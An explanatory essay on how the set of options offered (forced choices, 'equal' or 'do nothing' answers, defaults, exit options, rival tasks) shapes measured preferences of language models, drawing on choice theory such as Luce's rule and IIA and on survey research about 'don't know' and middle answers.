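# How the options offered change what language models appear to prefer

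## How a model's preferences are measured, and where the menu enters

Researchers measure the preferences of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much as economists measure those of people, by offering options and recording which ones the model picks. A preference in this sense is a disposition to choose one thing over another. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use the word this way for 20 models and take no position on whether any of them has experiences. The result depends on both the model and the *option menu*, the full set of answers or actions open to the model in one choice, including any way of not choosing. The researcher writes the menu, and changing it can shift the measured preference even if the model stays the same.

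A researcher can ask a model in several ways which of two tasks it prefers, such as (A) sorting 40 words alphabetically or (B) writing four metaphors about regret.

- A or B, and nothing else. This is a *forced choice*.
- A, B or "equal". The extra answer is a *neutral option*. "It depends" is another.
- A, B or "do nothing". The extra answer is an *opt-out*.
- "Your task is A. Reply B to switch." Task A is now the *default*, the option that takes effect unless the model changes it.
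- A or B, with leave to end the conversation at any turn. This standing permission is an *exit option*.
- A, B or a rival task C, say sorting 80 words.

The two original tasks are the same in all six versions. A model that picks the metaphors in three out of four forced choices might pick them less often once it can answer "equal" or do nothing. It might even switch to sorting once sorting is the default. Some of these shifts would be sensible, but others would cast doubt on the first measurement.

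### From an answer to a number

A language model writes text in *tokens*, units as small as a single letter. Before each token it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, start from this formula:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

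Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the output more or less random. If the prompt ends with "I choose Option", the next token should be A or B. Dividing one probability by the other cancels everything else on the list:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{u_A - u_B}{\tau}$$

The left side is the *log-odds* of A against B, the usual measure of how strong a preference is. Buchanan and Foster prove that the softmax rule is equivalent to a standard economic model of choice, in which a person adds random noise to the utility of each option and chooses the one with the highest total. Economists have to infer people's utilities, but researchers can read a model's logits from a single run if its weights are public. Companies that sell access to closed models usually hide the logits, so researchers ask those models the same question many times and count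 the answers.

The model can also answer outside the menu. When Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the offered labels, while most of the other models put almost none there. Researchers usually drop such answers, so even a "forced" choice leaves out some of what the model would have written.

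The log-odds of a win rate are the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. If the model picks the metaphors in 75 trials out of 100, the odds are 75 to 25, or 3, and the log-odds are $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. An even split gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. The conversion is useful because win rates are compressed near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70.

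With many options, researchers compare them in pairs and fit a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each option $i$ one score $\theta_i$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

The gap between two scores is then the predicted log-odds. If metaphors beat sorting by 1.10 and crossword clues beat metaphors by 1.10, crossword clues should beat sorting by 2.20, a win rate of 90%, even if nobody has tested that pair. *Elo ratings*, familiar from chess, are the same scores multiplied by about 174. Wang and colleagues report their results in Elo, and the gap between a model's most and least preferred types of question was typically over 600 points, equivalent to a 97% win rate. Other studies fit similar models, including *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025).

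One score per option often predicts a model's choices well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted scores for seven models in four domains (religions, animals, countries and policies) and predicted on average 94.4% of the pairwise choices they had held back from the fitting. But Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found cycles that no single ranking plus random noise could produce. They gave seven open-weight models every pairing of 50 items, in both orders and four wordings. In dilemmas about a runaway car, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The inconsistencies remained when the researchers held wording and order fixed. A mixture of several rankings often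 fitted better than one, as if the ranking behind the choices changed from trial to trial, though for Gemma 4 31B one ranking was enough on these dilemmas.

The two findings are compatible, since a single ranking can predict most of a model's choices and still be wrong about how the model makes them. More important for menus, the held-out choices in such tests are also forced choices between two options. A good fit therefore shows that the scores predict more choices of that kind, but it is no evidence about other kinds of menu.

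### Position bias

A *position bias* is a tendency to pick an option because of its place or label in the list. The clearest way to show it is to offer the same option twice. Buchanan and Foster labelled one portfolio both A and B, so an unbiased chooser would pick each label equally often. Gemma 4 31B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one label almost every time.

The standard remedy is to ask in both orders. Suppose a model picks the first option 90% of the time when it is the metaphors and 60% of the time when it is the sorting. The log-odds of picking the first option are then 2.20 and 0.41. The position effect adds to both figures, while the preference between the tasks changes sign when they swap places. Half the difference, 0.90, estimates the preference, and half the sum, 1.30, estimates the position effect. After the correction, the metaphors win about 71% of the time. Averaging their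 raw win rates (90% and 40%) would give 65%, which understates the preference.

The correction for position can be large. Wang and colleagues include a term for position in their Bradley–Terry fit, and for Llama 3.3 70B choosing between occupational tasks it was 964 Elo, or odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first option. The bias can also vary by task within the same model, so a single measurement can't be used to correct for it everywhere. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option by 284 Elo when choosing between questions to answer, and the first by 196 Elo when choosing between occupational tasks.

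The order of the options affects newer models less when a question has a right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer through all four places of a multiple-choice test. Accuracy varied by 15.3 points for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and by 3.6 for GPT-5.2, while models that reason at length before answering showed almost no effect. That last result does not carry over reliably to preferences, where there is no correct answer to offset the bias. The reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested did have smaller biases on average, but gpt-oss-120b, which always reasons, still favoured the first of two occupational tasks by 346 Elo, which means it would choose the first of two equally valued tasks about 88% of the time.

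### Indifference and indeterminate preference

An even split between two tasks after the correction can mean at least two quite different things. *Indifference* means the model values the two options equally, so a small improvement to either decides the choice. This is likely with two lists of 40 words to sort. If one list is cut to 35, a model that dislikes sorting should choose it. An *indeterminate preference* means the model has no settled ranking of the options. For example, it might split evenly between writing four metaphors about regret and helping a tenant answer an eviction notice, and still split evenly when the number of metaphors drops to three.

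Formally, an indifferent chooser ranks each option at least as high as the other, while a chooser with an indeterminate preference ranks neither at least as high as the other. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) argues that people's expressed preferences, besides varying randomly, shift systematically with how the options are presented. Random noise would not produce those systematic shifts, which is a reason to model some human preferences as indeterminate rather than as a complete ranking with noise added.

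Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) object in *Mind the Gap* that a forced choice collapses strength of preference, indifference and uncertainty into a single outcome. An even split could also come from a model that always takes the first option, if the order is random, or from one that switches between two opposed rankings. Researchers add neutral options to try to distinguish these cases.

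### Stated and revealed preferences

A *stated preference* is what a respondent says it prefers, while a *revealed preference* is what its choices imply. For example, a model might rank honesty above kindness when asked about the two values in the abstract, but choose a kind answer over an honest one when responding to a beginner's bad novel.

Researchers disagree about how real a choice must be to count as a revealed preference. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, include decisions in concrete but hypothetical scenarios, and Mahajan and colleagues do much the same with written moral dilemmas. Wang and colleagues reject this usage because the model doesn't control what happens in a hypothetical scenario, such as one about a runaway trolley. They prompt the model to name its choice on the first line and then start the task. (They cut the occupational tasks off after 300 tokens,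 but the model had no information about this limit when it chose.) Mazeika and colleagues describe states of the world and ask the model which one it would prefer, and they call this method stated preference.

The dispute bears directly on the menu because "do nothing" is just another answer in a hypothetical question, but spares the model work when it has to carry out its choice.

### What rests on these measurements

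The most direct use of preference measurements is to describe which outcomes a model ranks above others, and how consistently, as an account of its values. They may also be part of the evidence about welfare if AI systems have interests that matter morally, which Wang and colleagues give as one reason to measure preferences. A forced choice is weak evidence about welfare because it only ranks the options. A model that always picks metaphors over sorting might welcome both tasks, or might avoid both if it could, and its choice would be the same in either case.

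The third use is to predict what a model will choose on a user's behalf. Someone who hands an investment decision to a model cannot specify every tradeoff in advance, so the rest depends on the model's own tendencies. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were averse to risk, but the degree varied by a factor of nearly four, so the same instruction can lead to different portfolios. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) extends this concern to whole markets, where many such agents' purchases add up to demand. An agent also has to notice when the user's known preferences don't determine a choice. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer, in cases where the ranking didn't determine the answer. The models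 almost always picked the bundle with the best single item, even when the other bundle had 20 items, and seldom flagged this as an assumption.

Zhou and Ackerman tried to use outcomes that models ranked highly as incentives for better work, but found no reliable effect. It is safest to use a measured preference to predict choices that resemble the ones used to measure it, including in the options offered.

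### Which menu changes should matter

Some changes to the menu must be allowed to change the choice, because otherwise the model would have to ignore real differences in what it is offered. But if every change were allowed to, no measurement could fail. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, separate the two kinds of change by splitting a choice problem into a set of alternatives, $A$, and a *frame*, $f$, which is information that has no bearing on a rational assessment of the alternatives but affects the choice anyway. Their examples include the order of names on a ballot and a retailer's default.

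Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a practical test for separating features of an option from features of the act of choosing: imagine that someone else makes the decision for the chooser. A car's colour stays the same whoever picks the car, so colour belongs to the option. Features that concern only the act of choosing do not carry over when someone else decides. Bernheim and Rangel grant that analysts will sometimes draw the line in different places.

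Applied to the two tasks, the test gives roughly this:

| Change to the menu | What it alters | What may reasonably change | What should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order or the labels | Presentation | Nothing | The choice and its strength |
| Add "equal" or "it depends" | The answers available | How often the model names a task | Which task leads when it names one |
| Add "do nothing" | What is on offer | Both tasks may lose choices | Which task leads among the rest |
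| Add a rival task | What is on offer | The rival may win | The ranking of the original two |
| Mark one task as the default | Presentation, if switching is free and the default carries no advice | Nothing, on those conditions | The choice and its strength |
| Allow the model to leave at any turn | How far a choice commits the model | Either task may gain | The ranking, if leaving is equally easy and useful in both |

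The *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) is a stricter standard for added options. It requires that even the odds of choosing one of the original two tasks over the other stay the same. A *stable reading* is a measured preference that keeps its direction, and ideally its strength, through changes that should not matter.

The rows that are hardest to classify are those where a small change of wording moves a menu from one category to another. "Equal" can simply report indifference, but its meaning depends on what the model expects to happen next. If the researcher will then toss a coin between the tasks, choosing "equal" means choosing a lottery, and if no task follows, it means opting out. Defaults raise a similar problem. A model that reads "your task is A" may reasonably take it as a hint about what the user wants, and staying with A is then a sensible response to the user's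 wishes rather than a report of which task the model prefers. Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating information as a frame when it is relevant to the choice. Before calling a shift in the answers a bias, an experimenter has to show that the new menu left both the options and the question unchanged.

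## What choice theory says a menu may and may not change

A new option takes its share of choices from the options already on the menu, so some of their shares will fall even if nothing else changes. Choice theory offers a baseline for how the shares should change, but the baseline has well-known exceptions. A shift in a model's answers is hard to interpret until the researcher has ruled out those exceptions.

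### Luce's rule

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the baseline in 1959. Each option $i$ has a positive strength $v_i$, and the probability of choosing it from a menu $S$ is its share of the total strength on that menu:

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case with two options, where $v_i = e^{\theta_i}$. Dividing the probability of A by that of B cancels the sum:

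$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)} = \frac{v_A}{v_B}$$

The right side does not depend on the rest of the menu, so the odds between A and B are the same on every menu that includes both, which is IIA. IIA in turn implies Luce's rule. If the odds between any two options never change, a researcher can pick one option as a reference, give it strength 1, and set every other option's strength to the odds of choosing it over the reference. Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the proof in *Prism-1*, which requires only that every option has some chance of being chosen.

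Suppose the four metaphors have strength 3 and the 40-word sorting task has strength 1. In a forced choice, the model picks the metaphors 75% of the time. Adding "do nothing" with strength 4 brings the total to 8, so the metaphors fall to 37.5%, sorting falls to 12.5%, and "do nothing" takes the other 50%. The odds of metaphors over sorting are still 3 to 1, and the log-odds are still 1.10. The metaphors' share fell because the new option is attractive, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model likes metaphors less. If the two tasks had instead ended up at 25% each, the preference between them would have been unstable.

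Under IIA, a new option can become the top choice, but it can't change which of the old options ranks highest. Teng and colleagues, who study models that pick tools and web page elements, value this property as a defence against attackers who slip an extra option into the list. Such an attacker could succeed only if the model chose the added option, not by changing how it chooses among the others.

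People don't follow Luce's rule very closely, even when choosing between two options. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews an experiment with three gambles of about equal expected value. A 29% chance of $3 beat a 5% chance of $17.50 in 59% of choices, and the $17.50 gamble beat a 9% chance of $9.70 in 72%. Under Luce's rule these odds multiply, so the $3 gamble should beat the $9.70 gamble 79% of the time, but it won only 51%. The likely explanation is that people gave more weight to the prizes when comparing the $17.50 and $9.70 gambles, because 5% and 9% look much alike.

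Even perfect agreement with Luce's rule in pairs would not show that the rule holds for larger menus. Blavatskyy (2024), in *Debreu's choice model*, constructs a model that matches the rule in every choice between two options but departs from it when there are three. According to *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Luce's original test requires data from all possible menus, and ten tasks make 1,013 menus of two or more. Refuting the rule takes much less data than confirming it, since it is enough to find two menus in which the odds of choosing one option over another reliably differ.

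### Near-duplicate options

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection to IIA in 1960. His example, as Blavatskyy notes, involved a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony with a different conductor. Suppose a listener offered any two of them picks each half the time. Luce's rule then gives all three the same strength, so adding the second Beethoven cuts Debussy's share from a half to a third. That seems wrong for a listener who is really choosing between Debussy and Beethoven. More plausibly, Debussy keeps its half and the two versions of the symphony get a quarter each. This doubles the odds of Debussy against the original Beethoven, so the listener has violated IIA for a good reason.

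The problem arises because the economic model behind the softmax formula adds independent random noise to each option. But the appeal of two versions of a Beethoven symphony mostly rises and falls together, because a listener in the mood for Beethoven is in the mood for both.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, turn the objection into a test. They add a paraphrase of option B and calculate the log-odds of A against B alone, and of A against B and its paraphrase together. For an exact copy, Luce's rule predicts no change in the log-odds against B alone and a fall of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, against the pair. Under elimination by aspects, the chooser picks a feature, discards the options without it, and repeats until one is left. This theory instead predicts a rise of 0.69 against B alone and no change against the pair.

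Adding a second list of 40 words could reasonably raise the odds of choosing the metaphors over the first list from 3:1 to as much as 6:1. Teng and colleagues therefore call the choice axiom "a requirement, not a law". A researcher who wants to use the axiom as a test should add an option that resembles neither of the original two, or count near-duplicates as one option before calculating the odds.

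### Menus that carry information

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, objects more generally that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss two of his examples. In one, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket out of politeness, but takes an apple when there are two. In the other, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine is evidence about the acquaintance's house, and Sen calls this kind of information the epistemic value of the menu.

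Both examples go further than Debreu's. Adding a second Beethoven recording only takes choices away from other options, whereas adding a second apple makes the guest more likely to take the first. This violates even *regularity*, the principle that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing another.

Bossert and Suzumura reply that a single ranking can still explain such choices if the analyst includes the norm. They represent a norm as a list of menus and the options it forbids on each, and require the chooser to take the best of what remains. One ranking then explains what a guest does on both menus if he prefers an apple to nothing but never takes the last one. For the tea example, the solution is to describe the outcomes more fully. Tea in a house that seems free of cocaine ranks above staying at home, and staying at home ranks above tea in a house where people use cocaine.

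Bossert and Suzumura place no restriction on where the norms come from, so an analyst could explain any choice after seeing the data by inventing a norm that forbids every other option. An explanation that appeals to a norm therefore needs independent evidence for that norm.

An experiment can test whether adding an option changes a language model's choices by giving it information, as Sen argued a menu can. A "do nothing" option might suggest that refusing is acceptable, and a rival task of sorting 80 words might suggest that the user has a lot of sorting to do. To check, the researcher can give the information without the option, for example by mentioning that someone else is already sorting the 80-word list. If the odds between the original options shift as much as they did when the 80-word task was on the menu, the information is probably responsible. If they don't shift at all, Sen's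 argument is much less likely to explain the original change.

### Why a language model can break IIA

The softmax formula is Luce's rule with $v_i = e^{u_i/\tau}$, so within a single prompt any language model satisfies IIA by arithmetic alone. Suppose a prompt offers metaphors, sorting and "do nothing", and the logits for the three labels are 2.1, 1.0 and 2.4. At a temperature of 1, the log-odds of metaphors against sorting are 1.1, and they remain 1.1 if the researcher deletes "do nothing" from the results and rescales the other two probabilities.

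A real test needs a second prompt that never offered "do nothing", and the model computes all its logits afresh for that prompt. Buchanan and Foster therefore write the logit as $u_i(x)$, where $x$ is the prompt. If $x'$ is the prompt with the extra option, IIA requires

$$u_A(x) - u_B(x) = u_A(x') - u_B(x')$$

The design of an ordinary language model doesn't guarantee this. These models are transformers, so the computation at each token draws on the tokens before it. The answer comes after the whole list, so the text of a third option can affect the scores of the other two. If the logits for metaphors and sorting are 1.6 and 1.2 in the two-option prompt, the log-odds there are 0.4 rather than 1.1. The model then violates IIA, even though its probabilities follow Luce's rule exactly in both prompts.

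*Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) gives a small example of how such interactions can reverse a choice. Each option has a base score, and every rival on the menu adds something to it. When option *c* is present, *a* scores 1.1 and *b* scores 0.8. When *d* replaces *c*, *a* scores 0.7 and *b* scores 0.9. The base scores stay the same, but *c* adds much more to *a*'s score than *d* does.

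Researchers have observed such shifts after removing a survey answer (*Measuring the Machine*, 2026) and after adding options to a classification task (*Rigel-Ladon*, 2026; Rajput and colleagues).

A model can be designed to rule them out. Teng and colleagues prove that a transformer is guaranteed to satisfy IIA and ignore the order of the options only if no token that helps to score one option has access to another option. Their system, Prism-1, reads each option in a separate block and applies a softmax to the resulting scores. This guarantee is of limited use for measuring preferences, because it makes the scores consistent by preventing the model from comparing the options. It doesn't show that the same model would choose consistently from an ordinary list. The method also fits poorly when an answer depends on the other options, as "none of the above" and "neither" do. Adding a third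 task, for example, changes what the model would turn down by answering "neither".

### Indifference, indeterminate preference and deferral

Luce's rule gives every option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so the rule cannot represent an indeterminate preference. Standard utility theory also assumes *completeness*, which means that for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) shows how to do without this assumption. Lederman (2023) quotes Aumann as calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. In Aumann's version, an option that the chooser prefers still gets a higher utility, but a higher utility no longer implies a preference. The same caution applies to the scores that researchers fit to a model's choices, because a Bradley–Terry fit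 will rank two options even if the model has no ranking of them.

People sometimes change their answer when asked the same question again. Rieskamp and colleagues describe a study in which 53 people made 100 choices between gambles in each of five sessions, and changed 11% of their answers between the first session and the second. They had to pick one gamble each time, so some of the changes may have come from indifference rather than inconsistency.

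Philosophers use a different test, which works by improving one option slightly. The philosopher Ruth Chang imagines a choice between a career in law and one in philosophy, where neither seems better than the other. Would another $1,000 of salary make the law career better than the philosophy career? If the two were exactly equal, it would have to, but to many people it seems that it wouldn't. Writing A for the law career, A+ for the version with more money and B for philosophy, the argument goes like this:

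1. The chooser prefers neither A to B nor B to A.
2. The chooser prefers A+ to A.
3. The chooser does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If the chooser were indifferent between A and B, then preferring A+ to A would mean preferring A+ to B.
5. So the chooser is not indifferent between A and B, and has no settled ranking of them.

The weak point is step 4, which is a form of *transitivity*. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) points out that anyone who insists on completeness can accept the first three steps, conclude that the chooser is indifferent between A and B, and give up transitivity instead. It also cites an experiment suggesting that most people do violate transitivity in cases like Chang's. The philosopher Donald Regan responds instead that a fully rational person would never hold the first three judgments together, and should admit to being unsure how the options compare.

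The test is still useful for language models, though it can't decide among these theories. A model might choose equally often between writing four metaphors and helping a tenant answer an eviction notice, but prefer writing three metaphors to writing four in 75% of trials. If it is indifferent between the first two tasks and follows Luce's rule, it should also prefer writing three metaphors to helping the tenant 75% of the time. A result near 50% would suggest an indeterminate preference.

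A result of 55% would be harder to interpret. The gambles show that people can exaggerate a difference between two similar options, and a model might likewise care about the number of metaphors mainly when comparing one set of metaphors with another. Distinguishing 55% from an even split would also take about 780 trials (for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level). A better test would make the improvement larger in steps and try improving the tenant task as well. If the model is indifferent, a small improvement to either task should be enough to make the model prefer it, whereas if its preference is indeterminate, there should be a range of improvements over which neither task clearly wins. The comparison between three metaphors and four is an essential control, because without it a model that always picks the first option could seem to have indeterminate preferences.

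*Deferral* means putting off the choice or leaving it to someone else. Unlike indifference and indeterminacy, it is an action, and a chooser can have many reasons for it. An indifferent chooser gains little by waiting and might as well pick at random, while one with an indeterminate preference may defer in the hope that more information will help. A chooser with a clear ranking may also defer because both options are bad or because the decision belongs to the user. The abstention rate alone therefore can't measure indeterminacy. A researcher can learn more by improving one option after the model abstains, since an indifferent model should then choose the improved option.

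### How an opt-out can change the average

Researchers usually average over many prompts, and this creates a problem that has nothing to do with unstable preferences. Imagine that half of the requests in an experiment are polite and half are insulting, and that the model follows Luce's rule in both, with these invented strengths:

| Request | Strengths: metaphors, sorting, "do nothing" | Metaphors in a forced choice | Metaphors, sorting, "do nothing" with the opt-out |
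|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 8, 1, 1 | 89% | 80%, 10%, 10% |
| Insulting | 1, 1, 18 | 50% | 5%, 5%, 90% |
| Average | | 69% | 42.5%, 7.5%, 50% |

In forced choices, the model picks the metaphors about 69% of the time. When it can opt out, it names a task in half of its responses and picks the metaphors in 85% of those, which raises the log-odds from 0.82 to 1.73. This increase comes from a change in the mix of requests, not from a stronger preference. On both menus, the odds of picking the metaphors are 8 to 1 for polite requests and even for insulting ones. But the model opts out of most of the insulting requests, so nine in ten of the remaining choices come from polite ones.

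The same effect can change which task the model chooses more often. Suppose the strengths of the metaphors, the other task and the opt-out are 3, 6 and 1 for polite requests and 8, 1 and 81 for insulting ones. The model then chooses the metaphors in 61% of forced choices, but with an opt-out available, it chooses them in only 39% of the cases where it picks a task. It again satisfies IIA for both kinds of request.

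The remedy is to calculate the log-odds separately for each kind of request and then average them. In the table, this gives 1.04 with or without the opt-out. It takes a lot of data, because 100 insulting requests with an opt-out yield only about ten choices between the tasks. The researcher also has to know which differences between prompts matter, and some may be invisible. For example, a model that reasons before it answers can follow different reasoning each time it gets the same prompt. If some lines of reasoning usually end in "do nothing", the choices between the tasks come disproportionately from the others. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often fits better than a single ranking, which makes this more than a theoretical concern.

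### What to expect from each menu change

Suppose once more that a model prefers the metaphors to the sorting by 3 to 1 in forced choices. If the preference is stable, then for each kind of request, and after correction for position, a researcher should find the following:

- With "do nothing" or an unrelated rival task on the menu, both original tasks lose the same proportion of their choices and the odds stay at 3 to 1. An added option that the model almost never picks should change almost nothing, which makes it a particularly clean test.
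- With a second list of equal length and appeal to sort, the metaphors' share ends up between 60%, as Luce's rule predicts, and 75%, if the model treats the two lists as one option. A share above 75% would fit neither account.
- With "equal" on the menu, the metaphors still lead among the answers that name a task. Luce's rule keeps the odds at 3 to 1, although some statistical models with ties let them grow. If "equal" reports indifference, shortening the list of words slightly should turn those answers into choices of sorting. An "it depends" that reports an indeterminate preference should often survive the same change.
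- With either task as the default, the odds stay at 3 to 1, provided that switching is free. If they move because the model takes the default for the user's wish, the shift should disappear once the prompt explains that a coin toss picked the default.
- With permission to leave at any turn, the odds stay at 3 to 1 if the model would be equally likely to leave either task, and would gain as much by leaving. If it would often abandon the sorting halfway, sorting may reasonably gain, because choosing it now commits the model to less. In that case the model should actually leave the sorting more often than the metaphors.

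## Survey evidence: "don't know", middle answers and refusals

Survey researchers tested neutral options decades before anyone gave a questionnaire to a language model. Their usual method is the split ballot, in which they divide respondents at random, give each half the same question with a different list of answers, and compare the results.

In the 1970s, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked half of a sample of Americans whether Russia's leaders were basically trying to get along with the United States. About 50% agreed, 35% disagreed, and 15% volunteered that they didn't know. For the other half, interviewers added a *no-opinion filter*, a remark that not everyone has an opinion and that it was fine to say they had none. "Don't know" rose to 38%, while agreement fell to 39% and disagreement to 23%. But among people who took a side, the share agreeing changed little,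 from 59% to 63%.

Schuman and Presser found much the same with a *middle alternative*, an answer such as "keep things as they are" between two opposing ones. Offering it typically led another 10% to 20% of respondents to choose it, and the odds between the two sides usually stayed about the same, as IIA requires.

George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether to repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act, a law that never existed. Without a filter, about a third gave an opinion, and adding a filter removed most of these answers. Less educated people say "don't know" more often on ordinary questions, but better educated people say it more often on fictitious or very obscure ones. The invented opinions need not be random. Someone who distrusts the government might guess what a Public Affairs Act does and answer accordingly.

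### Does "no opinion" remove noise or discard opinions?

Many survey researchers concluded that offering a "no opinion" answer improves the data, because people who have no opinion no longer feel pressure to make one up. The psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that it also gives people who do have an opinion an easy way to avoid working out what it is. He called this *satisficing*, which means giving an acceptable answer with little effort.

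The two accounts lead to different predictions about what happens when researchers leave the option out. If the option mainly removes noise, answers should become less consistent over time without it. If it mainly discards real opinions, the quality of the answers should hold up and the survey should gain usable ones.

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues tested this with nine experiments in three household surveys (*The impact of no opinion response options on data quality*, 2002). Leaving out "no opinion" did not reduce the quality of the answers, measured by their consistency over time and by how they responded to a deliberate change in the question. The option appealed most to the least educated respondents and to those who put in little effort, and more people chose it later in the survey. These results all fit satisficing. The option also appealed more to people who answered in secret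 than to those who answered aloud. That fits the older account at least as well, since people may not want to look ignorant in front of an interviewer.

Many survey organisations took this as a reason not to offer "don't know". Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, object that the evidence comes from older survey methods, mainly face-to-face and telephone interviews. In their own online experiment, offering "don't know" did change estimates of opinion, mostly among less informed people and on issues that get little attention.

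In 2014, Patrick Sturgis, Caroline Roberts and Patten Smith asked people who had chosen "neither agree nor disagree" in a survey what they had meant. The great majority had no opinion, and moving their answers to "don't know" changed the survey's conclusions. Using "neither" to mean "don't know" was more common among people who were more interested in the subject, the opposite of what satisficing predicts. They seem to have felt that they ought to have a view and found "neither" less embarrassing to say than "don't know".

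Researchers can easily copy the follow-up question in experiments on models, but Krosnick's explanation is harder to apply. A model that replies with a single letter does the same amount of computation whichever letter it writes, so answering "don't know" saves no computation, though a reasoning model could in principle save some by cutting its reasoning short. Training is a more likely source of neutral answers in models, since developers often train chatbots to avoid taking sides.

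### Adding and removing answers in surveys of models

Researchers give questionnaires to models for two purposes. Some want the model's own answers, so they ask the question without describing anyone. Others describe a person and ask the model to predict or imitate that person's answer. Only the first kind of study bears directly on what a model prefers.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, ran the survey experiments on nine models, asking for the models' own answers. They took 126 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys and sampled 50 answers to each version of a question. In one test they added "don't know" to a scale that already had a middle answer. Among people, this moves some of those without a view from the middle answer to "don't know". In the other test they removed the middle answer, which pushes people towards the moderate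 answers on either side. The table gives the average changes in percentage points, where "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Respondent | Middle answer, after adding "don't know" | Moderate answers, after removing the middle |
|---|---|---|
| People | Falls | Rise |
| Llama 2 7B | −4.3 | +1.1 (n.s.) |
| Llama 2 13B | −4.1 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | +1.3 (n.s.) | +20.1 |
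| Llama 2 13B Chat | +0.2 (n.s.) | +21.3 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | −1.6 | +26.5 |
| Solar | −1.9 | +17.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +11.9 | +25.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | −0.1 (n.s.) | +2.0 (n.s.) |

Five models shifted as people do when "don't know" became available, though by less than five points. GPT-3.5 Turbo instead chose the middle answer 11.9 points more often, which violates regularity. But its answers to these questions also shifted by 14.8 points when the researchers scrambled the letters inside words, which people can still read. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 11.9-point increase came from the new option.

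The larger numbers in the right-hand column don't show that a model treats the middle answer as people do. Luce's rule also predicts that when the middle answer is removed, some of the choices it used to attract will go to the moderate answers.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises other questions in the study, which added phrases such as "don't you agree" to test whether models tend to say yes. The criticism doesn't affect the two tests in the table, which only added or removed an answer. The main limitation of these two tests is their age. The researchers also tried GPT-4 but left it out because it so rarely picked one of the offered answers.

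A second problem is that models may be responding to the labels. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey, again without describing a respondent. The models favoured the answer labelled "A", even when it was not first in the list. Once the researchers averaged over every order of the answers, the models without instruction training chose each answer about equally often on nearly every question. The split in people's answers varies far more from one question to the next. For example, about half of Americans are male, but very few gave birth in the past year.

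Suppose one of five answers is "don't know" and results are averaged over orders that list each answer first equally often. A model that always writes "A" will choose "don't know" 20% of the time, which could be mistaken for a meaningful abstention rate. Reporting the results for each order separately would expose the problem.

### Political questionnaires and refusals

The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that 10 of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models had used prompts meant to force one of the four answers. They then gave the test to ten models without such prompts, asking for the models' own opinions.

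Most of the models seldom picked an answer. Three of the four GPT models never did, and the fourth did so once. Llama 2 13B gave a valid answer to 45% of the statements, and a version of Mistral 7B had the highest rate, at 76%. The researchers read 100 of the invalid responses. In 95 of them the model wrote that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Only six were outright refusals. A single "neither" option would have put most of these responses in the same category.

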